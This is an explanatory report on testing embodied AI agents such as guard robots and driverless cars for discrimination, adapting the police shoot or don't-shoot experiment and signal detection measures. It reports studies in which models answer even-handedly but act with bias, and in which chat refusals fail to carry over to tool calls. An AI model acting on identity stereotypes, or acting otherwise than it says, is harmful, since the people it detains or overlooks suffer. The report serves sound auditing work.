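# Testing whether AI agents act differently toward people of different identities

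## What counts as a discriminatory action by an AI agent

An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs move a body or a vehicle, real or simulated. Examples include driverless cars, delivery robots, humanoids that tidy rooms and machines that patrol buildings. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists security patrols and elder care among the jobs such systems already do. The news outlet Proof News counted at least 21 deployments of security robots in the United States over the past decade, according to Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026).

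Researchers have spent years measuring what language models write about women, Muslims or disabled people. With an embodied agent, they also need to measure whom it stops, helps, avoids or ignores. This requires a definition of a discriminatory action and a basic understanding of how a model's output becomes movement, since that process determines where a person's identity can affect what the agent does and where a tester can look for the effect.

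### From a model's output to a movement

Some robots use a language model as a planner. Engineers give the robot a fixed list of skills, each with a short text label such as "go to the table", and a prompt describes the task and the scene. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known version called SayCan. For each label *l*, SayCan computes the probability *p(l | i)* that the language model would continue the prompt *i* with that label, and multiplies it by the probability that the robot can complete the skill in its present state. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product, using ordinary control software to run the motors. If the prompt mentions that the person in the room is deaf or Nigerian, those words can shift *p(l | i)* and so change which skill the robot carries out.

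Newer planners choose skills by calling them as software tools. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that watches live video and decides which navigation or movement function to call next. The function then handles the motor control. In another variant, the language model writes a short program using a fixed library of robot functions. *Weights or Skills?* (Jena, Wanaskar et al., 2026) surveys this approach at length.

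Self-driving cars tend to use vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, as advisers. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, uses one to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals at a crash site. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the model's output as "hints" and calls the model too slow for real-time control. A faster component combines camera, lidar and radar data to support immediate reactions, and a separate validation layer checks every proposed path. In other designs, the advice is a "meta-action", a single decision such as "stop" or "change lane", which *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as an interface between the model and the car's controller. Bias in the advice might therefore never affect how the car drives. Bias might also arise in the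 faster component, which does not explain its actions in words.

A vision-language-action model outputs a robot's movements directly. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the general form, in which the model receives camera images, an instruction and usually the positions of the robot's joints, and returns the next several actions. RT-2, the first model of this type, represented its actions as text tokens, while many later ones generate continuous motion. Google's current model can control a whole humanoid robot, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026). Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are taking a similar approach to self-driving cars, using one network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026).

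A planner leaves a readable record, such as "call security", and testers can run thousands of written scenarios at little cost. A movement model may produce no such label, so a tester who suspects that a robot keeps further away from some people has to measure the distance. Many machines combine these designs. Google, for example, pairs its planner with its movement model, so the planner can choose a skill fairly and the movement model can still carry it out unfairly.

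### The guard robot

Suppose a guard robot patrols an office lobby at night, and someone without a badge walks towards the lifts. The robot can let the person pass, or detain them by blocking the way and calling the police. Some people without badges are intruders, and others are employees who left theirs upstairs.

Detaining an intruder counts as a hit because the danger is real, and detaining an employee counts as a false alarm because there is no danger. The hit rate is the share of intruders the robot detains, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people it detains.

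An identity cue is anything the robot can use to identify which group a person belongs to. It may be a name on the visitor list, a label in a prompt ("a blind man"), a face, a skin tone or a wheelchair. Cues usually indicate more than one trait. Names that suggest race also suggest social class, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) confirmed for their own name list in *AgentFairBench*, so a test with names measures the response to all the traits those names suggest.

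To isolate the effect of an identity cue, a tester builds a matched set, a group of scenarios that differ only in that cue. The name changes, while the lobby, the hour, the clothes and the missing badge stay the same. If the robot detains the person in one version and lets them pass in another, the cause is either the cue or chance, since many models can give different outputs on identical input. A disparity is a difference in how often the agent takes an action toward members of different groups.

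A single disparity number is not enough because it combines wrongful detentions with correct ones. Suppose a robot is tested on 100 intruder scenarios and 100 employee scenarios, each in a version for group A and a version for group B. It detains 80 intruders in both versions, but 10 employees from group A and 25 from group B. Overall it detains 45% of A and 52.5% of B, and the 7.5-point disparity comes entirely from detaining innocent people. A second robot detains 10 employees from each group, but 80 intruders from A and 95 from B. Its overall disparity is also 7.5 points, but it treats innocent people from both groups alike and lets more intruders from A get away. If a company published only the overall disparity, the two robots would look equally bad.

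Whether false alarms or misses do more harm depends on the action. Detention hurts the person detained, so in the lobby the main worry is false alarms against employees. A car that brakes for someone on a crossing protects that person, so the group with the lower hit rate is in more danger.

### Direct discrimination, disparate impact and justified differences

Azeem and colleagues define direct discrimination as worse treatment of a person because of a personal characteristic such as gender or disability. American lawyers usually call this "disparate treatment". The guard robot discriminates directly if it detains an employee under one surname but would have let the same employee pass under another. Matched sets suit this definition well because they change only the characteristic, or at least a signal of it.

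Disparate impact is the burden that a neutral rule places on one group. If the robot detains anyone who fails to answer a spoken challenge within five seconds, it will repeatedly detain deaf employees, even though the rule doesn't mention disability. Azeem and colleagues point to a similar problem in earlier robotics research, in which planning algorithms for disaster response and delivery robots inherited patterns of age and race segregation in cities and so affected populations unequally.

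A matched set can completely miss disparate impact. Suppose a robot's rule requires people to answer a spoken challenge promptly. If the person does so in both versions, and only the word "deaf" differs, the robot behaves identically and passes the test, because the matching has removed the difference in behaviour through which the rule harms deaf people. To find the problem, a tester has to let people in each group behave as they really would, and then ask whether the rule is necessary or whether a written challenge on a screen would work as well.

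Some differences in treatment are justified, though. A self-driving car is right to give a wheelchair user more time to cross, even though this means treating people differently by disability. A rescue robot may also have good reason to help some people first because they are more vulnerable in a disaster. Azeem and colleagues argue that a security robot has no comparable reason to rate one nationality as more dangerous, because identity does not cause security risk.

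Some actions are hard to classify. A robot that stands far away from an autistic person might be respecting a preference or shunning them. Azeem and colleagues scored a large distance as harmful while granting that harm depends on viewpoint and social context. That seems defensible for a summary score, but another team could choose differently. A person's actual need is what justifies treating them differently, and a group label is often a poor guide to that need. For example, some blind people arrange their household objects very carefully, and a cleaning robot that acts on a general idea of what blind people want could do more harm than one that asks them what they want.

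Auditors have to state before an audit runs which actions count as harmful, where they expect no difference between groups, and where a difference is acceptable and in which direction. If they decide afterwards, they can find a reason for almost any result. There is some evidence that people do this. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of disparities from simulations in which a language model played characters of different groups. They asked which disparity in each pair more deserved a review. In one scenario, female characters set off an outdoor siren more often than male characters did when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, and another thought it realistic. Participants knew the choices were a model's but still often read them as facts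 about the groups.

### Why even-handed answers are not enough

A model can give an unbiased answer when asked whether one group is more dangerous than another, yet still choose differently when a name appears in the middle of a task. Tests therefore need to examine the model's actions, even though asking for its opinion would be much easier.

An agent can produce similar text about two people and still act differently toward them, partly because of how its planner selects an action. If the planner chooses "detain" whenever its probability exceeds one half, a model that assigns it 0.49 for one visitor and 0.51 for another will detain only the second, even though the two probabilities are almost the same. Morla and colleagues call this pattern "masking", though the models they tested did not show it in the way they had predicted.

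Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, compared language models' answers about groups with the choices the models made when playing members of those groups. They had six models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4o and including two open models, write 100 characters for each gender, racial group or political leaning in each of four scenarios. The models then made a decision as each character, such as whether to evacuate before a possible flood. The researchers also told the models that someone had evacuated and asked which group that person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" among the options. The answers to these direct questions showed little bias, but the characters' choices differed significantly between groups in nearly all the simulations. The more advanced models showed less bias in their answers and more in their choices.

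This is good evidence that what a model says can differ from what it chooses, but weak evidence about guard robots. The identity belonged to the character the model was playing, whereas a guard robot acts on somebody else. The instructions for writing each character also asked how likely that person would be to evacuate, so stereotypes may have entered with the character sketch, before any decision. The models are also old, but Alexander and colleagues repeated the approach with GPT-5.4 and collected 506 everyday scenarios with significant disparities, so the effect has not gone away. They searched for such cases, dropped scenarios with small early differences and rewrote failed ones up to three times, so the 506 cases don't show how common such disparities are. In these scenarios, too, the identity belongs to the character.

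Research on dangerous requests supports the same conclusion. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports on 2,304 prompts that tested whether models also refuse to carry out such requests with software tools when they refuse them in chat. They did not do so reliably. In the worst cases, the refusal failed to carry over for 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat. The prompts did not compare identity groups, so the result bears on discrimination only by analogy. Still, a planner that calls robot skills as tools produces the same kind of output as the models in these tests.

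An agent can reach a fair decision and fail to carry it out. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent gap between driving models' stated decisions and the paths they plan. To narrow it, the training method translates each planned path back into a decision such as "stop" and rewards the model when this matches its stated decision. An auditor could use the same comparison to check whether the two match less often when the pedestrian belongs to a particular group.

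### What physical action adds

People can filter or ignore a harmful sentence, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) points out that a forbidden tool call may do irreversible damage the moment it executes. With a robot, the damage can be bodily, and a collision can't be reversed the way an employer can reopen a rejected application. Perlo and colleagues give the example of a peacekeeping robot that discriminates by skin colour and mistakenly injures a passer-by.

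Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answers can close it, but the employee in the lobby did not agree to deal with the guard robot, cannot switch it off and may not know who runs it. The robot mostly detains people who do not pay for it, so complaints may be slow to reach anyone who could change it.

Supervisors also have too little time to approve each action. Kadam and Parsa note that movement models compute a few times a second while the robots need tens of commands a second, so the models issue several actions at once. Automatic checks are fast enough, but they catch only what their designers wrote into them. Waymo's validation layer, for example, tests each path against physical limits and traffic law. A car that braked lawfully for everyone, but slightly later for one group, could pass such a check every time.

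Psychologists have studied police shootings for two decades using timed laboratory games in which people must shoot armed targets and spare unarmed ones, while the experimenters vary the targets' race. This research is a useful model for testing AI agents because it records what people do under pressure instead of what they say about race, and because it counts hits (shooting armed targets) separately from false alarms (shooting unarmed ones).

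## The shoot or don't-shoot experiment and how it is scored

In February 1999, four plain-clothes police officers looking for a rape suspect in New York fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old West African immigrant standing in the doorway of his building, and killed him. Diallo was unarmed, but he had reached into his pocket, and the officers believed he was reaching for a gun. Nobody can know whether they would have fired at a white man who made the same movement, but psychologists can study how people respond to many such movements in a laboratory. *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2002) introduced a simple video game for this purpose, which psychologists call the shoot or don't-shoot task, or the first-person shooter task.

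### The game

Each round starts with one to four photographs of empty places, such as parks, station terminals and hotel entrances, each shown for half a second to a second. Then a young man appears in the last one, holding either a gun (a silver revolver or a black pistol) or something harmless (a can, a camera, a phone or a wallet). The player presses one button to shoot and another to hold fire. Because the number and length of the empty scenes vary, the player can't predict when or where the man will appear.

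Ten Black and ten white men posed for the pictures. Each appears four times, twice armed and twice unarmed, so the 80 rounds contain 20 of each combination of race and object.

Shooting an armed man earns 10 points and sparing an unarmed man earns 5. Shooting an unarmed man loses 20 points and failing to shoot an armed man loses 40. The 40-point penalty roughly imitates an officer's fear of being killed. The scoring favours shooting, since a player who cared only about points should shoot whenever the chance of a gun exceeds one in three.

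In the first study, 40 undergraduates had 850 milliseconds to respond. They made few mistakes, and race mainly affected their speed. On average, they shot armed Black men after 544 milliseconds and armed white men after 554. They took 623 milliseconds to decide not to shoot unarmed white men and 634 for unarmed Black men.

To test whether race would also change what players did, Correll and colleagues ran a second study in which they cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds and paid players by the point. Among the 39 players kept in the analysis, the difference now appeared in the errors. Players shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed white men, and failed to shoot about 7% of the armed Black men and 12% of the armed white men. Correll and colleagues called this pattern "shooter bias". Players later recognised the men's faces no better than chance, so race affected their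 decisions even though they had hardly taken in the individuals.

Two further studies looked for the cause. Among 45 students, shooter bias was stronger in those who thought American culture portrays Black people as violent (a correlation of 0.37), but it was not significantly related to their own prejudice scores. In the other study, 25 Black and 21 white adults from Denver showed similar amounts of bias. Correll and colleagues concluded that knowing the stereotype may be enough to produce the effect. The evidence is suggestive at best, because a correlation of 0.37 in 45 people is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.6. If the conclusion is right, it matters for language models, which are trained on a lot of text containing the stereotype.

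In the second study, six pictures produced unusually many errors. More than 90% of players shot the unarmed Black man in one of them. One man had a stripe on his shorts that could pass for a gun. Correll and colleagues reported their results without these pictures. With them included, the difference in wrongful shootings was no longer statistically significant, though the other results held.

### Showing the face first

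A year earlier, the psychologist Keith Payne had published the weapon identification task. A Black or white face appears on the screen, followed 200 milliseconds later by a picture of a gun or a hand tool. The player has to identify the object. Payne found that people recognised guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When pressed for time, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

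Payne's players sorted objects into categories, whereas Correll's decided what to do to a person. Payne's task also shows the face before the object, while the shooting task shows race and object at the same moment. Rivera-Rodriguez, Sherwood and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* that a researcher who records brain activity during the shooting task therefore can't tell which of the two caused a response. Showing the face first lets the researcher separate them. In their own version of Payne's task, the race of the face affected neither speed nor accuracy. Laboratories that have repeated the shooting task have not always found the same results either.

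An AI system can receive an identity cue before it sees the object it must judge, or at the same time. A guard robot might read a surname on the visitor list before its camera shows what the visitor is carrying, as in Payne's task, or its camera might capture the visitor's face and hands in a single frame, as in the shooting task. A tester should copy the timing the real robot would encounter, and could test both timings to see whether an early cue has more influence.

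### What an auditor gains from the design

Every round of the shooting task has a correct answer, which many tests of AI bias lack. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) had eleven models grade the urgency of emergency calls. One version of each call described the suspect as a Black man, and a matched version gave no race. In the most racially loaded scenario, seven of the models graded the English-language call as less urgent when the suspect was Black. The difference between the two grades does not show whether the models overcorrected for a stereotype, and would respond too slowly to a real threat, or overrated the threat when no race was given.

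In the task, half of the armed men and half of the unarmed men are Black, so players can't improve their accuracy by using race to guess who has a gun. This rules out a common defence of unequal treatment, that the decision-maker was only responding to real differences in risk between groups.

Finally, the task measures hits and false alarms separately. Some well-known bias tests for language models can't do this, because they involve no decision that could be right or wrong. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), models sorted words such as "revolver", "wallet" and "camera" under "black" or "white". In one printed example, the model put every weapon under "black", along with the wallet, and every other harmless object under "white". This sorting is good evidence of an association, but it doesn't measure how often the model would call the police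 on a man holding a wallet.

Tests with images can have a similar gap. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) showed models near-identical pictures of people who differed in race and gender. One model, mPLUG-Owl, mentioned a handgun when it described a Black man and a knife when it described a white woman, though neither weapon was in the picture. Both are false alarms of a sort. But a tester also needs pictures of people who do hold weapons, to tell whether a model invents weapons because it reports them too readily or because it is bad at recognising them.

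In the original design, each man appears both armed and unarmed, but the Black and white targets are different people, so the effect of one man's clothes or posture can be mistaken for an effect of race. Someone testing a robot can avoid this by editing a single image so that only the identity cue changes, which combines the shooting task with the matched sets described earlier.

### Separating sensitivity from criterion

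Signal detection theory separates two reasons why someone might make many false alarms. They may be poor at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, or they may act on little evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others to call an image abnormal.

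The theory assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, *x*, for danger. This amount varies within both kinds of case, but is higher on average for dangerous cases than for harmless ones. Suppose that *x* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both kinds of case, and has a mean of 0 for harmless cases and d′ ("d-prime") for dangerous ones. The distance between the means, d′, is the decision-maker's sensitivity. When d′ = 0, the two distributions are identical and the decision-maker can only guess.

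The decision-maker acts whenever *x* exceeds a threshold *k*. The false-alarm rate F is the share of the harmless distribution above *k*, and the hit rate H is the share of the dangerous distribution above *k*. A tester calculates d′ and *k* from these rates using the function z, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

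Since a share F of the harmless distribution lies above *k*, the threshold is k = −z(F). In the same way, z(H) = d′ − k, because the dangerous distribution has its mean at d′. Substituting for *k* gives the sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two distributions, d′/2. So c = k − d′/2, which simplifies to:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

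A negative c means that the decision-maker acts readily, and a positive c means that they hold back.

Correll and colleagues applied these formulas to their second study. Average sensitivity (d′) was almost identical, at 2.48 for Black targets and 2.47 for white ones, but the criterion was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for white ones. This means players could tell guns from phones about equally well whoever held them, but needed less evidence to shoot a Black man.

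These criteria are easier to understand as probabilities. At the threshold, the evidence is exp(d′ × c) times as likely to come from an armed man as from an unarmed one. Since half of the men were armed, the averages imply that players shot white men once the chance of a gun reached about 52%, and Black men once it reached about 36%. A threshold of 33% for everyone would have maximised their points. By that standard, players were about right with Black men and too reluctant to shoot white men. So c = 0 isn't necessarily the best criterion, and the evidence of bias is the difference between the thresholds for the two groups.

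The formulas can't show why c differs. Players might require less evidence before shooting Black men, or they might require the same amount but perceive every Black man, armed or not, as somewhat more threatening. Either would produce the same hits and false alarms. Researchers try to tell the two apart by analyzing response times with drift-diffusion models, which treat a decision as evidence building up over time.

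A single false alarm is even less informative. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile, CNN) describes how armed police handcuffed a student at a Maryland high school in 2025 after an AI gun detector flagged an empty crisp packet. The Baltimore Banner reported that the company and the school district said the technology had worked as intended. The detector might flag anything remotely suspicious, or it might be unable to tell crisps from guns. Finding out which would require testing it on many guns and many harmless objects.

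### Three groups in the lobby

Suppose that a tester runs the guard robot on a large number of lobby scenarios, with intruders and badgeless employees from three groups.

| Group | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 18% | 1.64 | −0.92 | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| C | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |

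The robot wrongly detains employees from B and C about twice as often as employees from A, but the cause is different for B than for C.

The robot distinguishes intruders from employees equally well in both groups, but it detains people from group B on weaker evidence. If half of the visitors without badges were intruders, it would detain someone from group A once the probability that they were an intruder passed 50%, and someone from B once it passed 28%. Raising the criterion for B to zero would make the robot detain 90% of intruders and 10% of employees from B, the same as for A. A few more intruders from B would then get past.

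The robot applies a neutral criterion to group C but is worse at telling intruders from other people. Perhaps its camera captures dark skin poorly in dim light, or its training data included few wheelchair users. Changing the threshold would only reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. If engineers raised it until the false-alarm rate for C fell to 10%, the hit rate would fall to about 66%. Fixing the problem would require better lighting, a better camera or more training examples.

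A tester who looked only at false alarms might recommend a higher threshold for both groups. That would help B, but the robot would be no better at judging people from C. Even for B, a separate threshold has the drawback that the robot would apply different rules to people based on identity. If the robot doesn't need to know the visitor's group, removing the name or label from its input would be a better solution.

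### Equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a fairness rule called "equalized odds", which requires the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to be equal across groups. An older rule, statistical parity, requires only that the overall rate of action be equal. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that equalized odds has the advantage that a perfectly accurate system can satisfy it even when the groups differ in how often the danger is real. If 10% of the badgeless visitors from one group and 5% of those from another were intruders, a robot that made no mistakes would detain twice as large a share of the first group, which would violate statistical parity.

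Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, equalized odds holds exactly when both d′ and c are equal across groups, because each pair of rates corresponds to one pair of d′ and c. The guard robot therefore violates equalized odds for B and for C. Equalized odds is a good test for detecting a problem, and d′ and c help to show whether the problem is in sensitivity, the decision threshold, or both.

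Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a weaker rule, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal hit rates. That rule suits a car that brakes for pedestrians, but an auditor of the guard robot who wanted a weaker rule would require equal false-alarm rates. The robot could meet that requirement for C by letting a third of the intruders through, which is a reason to publish both rates under any rule.

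### Running the task on an AI agent

No published study appears to have run the shooting task or Payne's task on an AI agent. The closest precedent is an informal test of Google's image-labelling service in 2020. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that the service labelled a thermometer "gun" in a dark-skinned hand and "tool" when the same hand had a light overlay. The images are matched and have a correct answer, but the test can't provide a hit rate because it used only one object and no real guns. Google apologised and raised the criterion for everyone by restricting the "gun" label to high-confidence results. That should reduce false alarms, but the software will also miss more real guns, and the gap between dark and light hands may remain.

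The measures d′ and c would probably be informative about AI agents. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used them to study whether language models act when they should, but did not look at identity. On an existing test of when to call a software tool, two small models had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, even though one rarely called the tool when it should have and the other called it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have.

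Dong and colleagues also found that adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity can shift its criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. Training models on correct answers instead raised their sensitivity and also shifted their criterion. These methods resemble the repairs that groups B and C need, but they changed how readily a model acts in general, and nobody has shown that they can remove a difference between identity groups.

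#### Choosing the task and making it hard enough

The agent needs a fixed choice between acting and not acting. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains that free-form answers to factual questions don't fit the standard signal detection formulas, because the model always produces an answer and there are no trials without a signal. A robot planner with fifty skills poses a similar problem, so the tester has to decide before the test which skills count as detaining someone and which count as letting them pass.

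Time pressure is harder to copy. It caused Correll's players to make errors, but telling a language model to hurry doesn't put it under the same pressure. One substitute is to limit how much the model can reason before it answers. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning in a word-association test and found that reasoning reduced some of the bias. Testers should use the same reasoning setting as the deployed robot, since a robot that must react in half a second may have no time to reason.

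The tester can also make the evidence less clear. *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content* (Wormwood, Lin and colleagues, 2019) added visual noise to Correll's pictures, showed each target for half a second and then gave people unlimited time to respond. The same approach would work for a robot's camera images. In written scenarios, the tester could make the clues to an intruder's intentions more ambiguous.

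An audit needs some difficult scenarios, because an identity cue has little room to influence an obvious case. In the police dispatch audit, the urgency assigned to a stabbing or a street fight in progress was nearly the same whether or not the caller said the suspect was Black. If every scenario were that clear, a biased agent could look fair.

Testers should also make new pictures, because a model trained on text about the original experiment might recognise it and answer more carefully than it would in a real lobby. The original task is famous, and the University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma* page links to an online demonstration.

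#### When an agent never makes a mistake

The formulas fail if the agent detains every intruder or no employees, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two remedies in simulations. One replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind that rate. The other, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the count of every outcome (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any rate is extreme. The log-linear correction usually came closer to the true d′ and consistently underestimated it, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction.

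Neither correction can make up for missing data, so when a robot makes no mistakes, its d′ depends on the number of scenarios. If it makes no mistakes in 20 intruder scenarios and 20 employee scenarios, the log-linear correction turns the hit rate into 20.5/21 and the false-alarm rate into 0.5/21, which gives a d′ of about 4.0. With 200 scenarios of each kind and still no mistakes, d′ is about 5.6. If a tester used 20 scenarios of each kind for one group and 200 for another, the robot would seem to judge the second group much more accurately, although it had made no mistakes with either.

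This will happen often with AI agents, because many give nearly the same answer every time they see the same input. Running one scenario a hundred times may produce a hundred identical answers, which tell us little more than one run would, so the variation has to come from many different scenarios. Even then, agents may not act gradually more often as the evidence gets stronger. The models that Dong and colleagues tested responded to whether a tool would help or harm, but hardly to how much it would.

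#### Using probabilities to trace the whole curve

A tester can often see how close each of an AI agent's decisions was, which is a large advantage over testing human players. Suppose the robot's planner gives "detain" a probability of 0.3 and "let pass" 0.6. The tester records the logarithm of 0.3/0.6 as the score for that scenario. After scoring every scenario this way, the tester picks a threshold, calculates the share of intruders and the share of employees who score above it, and repeats this for every possible threshold.

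Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity without assuming normal distributions, and it is 0.5 for an agent that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. If the tester plots each group separately, groups A and B would lie at different points on the same curve, while C would have a lower curve. The scores also help answer the question that human hits and false alarms leave open, because if the planner applies one fixed threshold to everybody, a difference in c must mean that the identity cue changed the scores.

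If a company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the tester can ask the agent to rate the danger on a scale. Stanislaw and Todorov note that a scale with six levels gives five points on the curve. The tester should check these ratings against the agent's actual choices.

When tracing the curve, an auditor should keep the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, at whatever value the robot uses. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether changing the temperature changes only the criterion, using three small open models and thousands of factual questions. As the temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved, but the area under the curve also rose by between 0.07 and 0.15.

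#### Checking the equal-variance assumption

The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence varies as much in dangerous cases as in harmless ones. A tester can't check this from yes-or-no answers alone, but can check it from ratings or probabilities by plotting z(H) against z(F) for all the thresholds. If both distributions are normal, the points form a straight line. Its slope is the standard deviation of the evidence in harmless cases divided by that in dangerous ones, so equal variances give a slope of 1. Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set. Those models were answering trivia questions, so robots may differ, but assuming equal variances would be unwise.

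Assuming the wrong slope could lead an auditor to choose the wrong repair. Suppose the true slope is 0.6, and the robot has a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 2% for one group, and 93% and 20% for another. These points can lie on a single curve, which would mean the robot judges both groups equally well and only its threshold differs. Yet the usual formula gives a d′ of about 2.8 for the first group and 2.3 for the second, so the auditor might order a better camera when the problem was the threshold. The area under the curve and an adjusted measure called d_a both avoid this error. With a slope of s, d_a is √(2/(1 + s²)) multiplied by the height at which the line crosses z(F) = 0.

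#### Preferences for one answer

Some models favour a particular word whatever the question. Dong and colleagues tested for this by asking whether using a tool was wise and then reversing the question, for example by asking whether it was a mistake. Of the 16 models they tested this way, four had seemed reluctant to act mainly because they preferred to answer "No". The other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers allowed for this. In an identity audit, such a preference should largely cancel out when the tester compares groups, if it is equally strong for each. It can still push the rates towards 0 or 1, so it is worth including both wordings.

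An audit also needs a different kind of sample from a psychology experiment. Correll and colleagues wanted to learn about people in general, so they averaged over dozens of players. A company that installs one model in a thousand robots needs to know about that model, and the main uncertainty is whether it would behave the same way in other scenarios. With 100 employee scenarios per group, the gap between false-alarm rates of 10% and 18% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. The variety of scenarios matters as much as their number. The original task used only ten faces of each race, and adding more players could not have shown whether ten different faces would have produced the same result.

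## Which shooting-bias results repeat

By 2015, psychologists had run the shooting task and its variants in at least 42 studies, with mixed results. In *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?*, Mekawi and Bresin (2015) averaged the studies' results in a meta-analysis, separately for each of five measures: the time players took to shoot armed targets, the time they took to spare unarmed ones, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion.

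Players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, slower to hold fire when Black men were unarmed than when white men were, and more likely to have a low threshold for shooting Black men, according to the summary quoted in Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black*. That summary does not list a general racial difference in false alarms (shooting unarmed men) or sensitivity (telling armed men from unarmed men). So there is good evidence that race affects how fast and how readily people shoot, but weaker evidence that they shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men.

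A meta-analysis also inherits the weaknesses of the studies in it. If some researchers reported only the measures that showed a difference, the averages will be too high. Preregistered experiments are a better check, because the researchers publish their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data.

### Police officers and civilians

*Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared police officers with the public. The researchers recruited 124 officers in Denver, 127 civilians from motor-vehicle offices in the same districts, and 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar. Participants had 850 milliseconds to respond.

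All three groups showed bias in speed. They shot armed Black men 8 to 12 milliseconds faster than they shot armed white men, and took 13 to 16 milliseconds longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

The criterion results varied more between groups. The civilians' criterion was 0.06 lower for Black targets than for white ones, which was the only statistically significant difference. The Denver officers' was 0.04 lower, and the officers from other states had almost the same criterion for both. Correll and colleagues concluded that training may keep stereotypes from affecting an officer's final decision, even though they still affect its speed.

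A significant difference in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ from each other. The direct test for a difference between the groups gave a p-value of 0.16, so samples would differ at least this much about one time in six even if all three groups were equally biased. A second experiment cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds and included only 31 officers and 45 civilians. The civilians again had a lower criterion for Black targets and the officers did not, and the p-value for the difference between the groups was 0.059. The bias in speed disappeared in both groups.

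The officers' advantage in accuracy is much clearer. In the second experiment their average d′ was 2.27, against 1.43 for the civilians.

To see whether practice could explain the officers' criteria, Correll and colleagues had 58 students play two games of 80 pictures on one day and two more 48 hours later. On both days, the students' criterion was lower for Black targets in the first game, but the difference disappeared in the second. The bias in speed persisted throughout.

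In *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020) gave some students practice on 116 pictures, then had them judge spoken numbers while they played the shooting game. The extra task brought the racial bias back. Practice seems to help people control their responses only when they have attention to spare.

### The German experiments

*Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2022) reports three preregistered experiments with Arab and white targets. In the first, 230 students at a police academy and 100 civilians had 630 milliseconds to respond. They showed no bias in speed or errors, and their criterion for shooting was nearly the same for Arab targets (−0.16) as for white ones (−0.14).

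The second experiment, with 134 police students and 156 civilians, gave players 850 milliseconds to respond. This time players shot armed Arab men after 587 milliseconds and armed white men after 598. They failed to shoot 6% of the armed Arab men and 10% of the armed white men, and their criterion was lower for Arab targets (−0.05 against 0.01). A third experiment repeated the second online with 191 civilians and showed the same pattern.

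Stelter and colleagues changed three things after the first experiment, and any of them could explain the different results. They lengthened the time limit, chose faces that looked more typical of each group, and showed equal numbers of each kind of picture, which a programming error had prevented the first time. They had predicted that the longer limit would produce bias in speed but not in errors or criterion, but bias appeared in all three measures. Mekawi and Bresin's meta-analysis had already suggested that the time limit affects bias in speed but not in errors.

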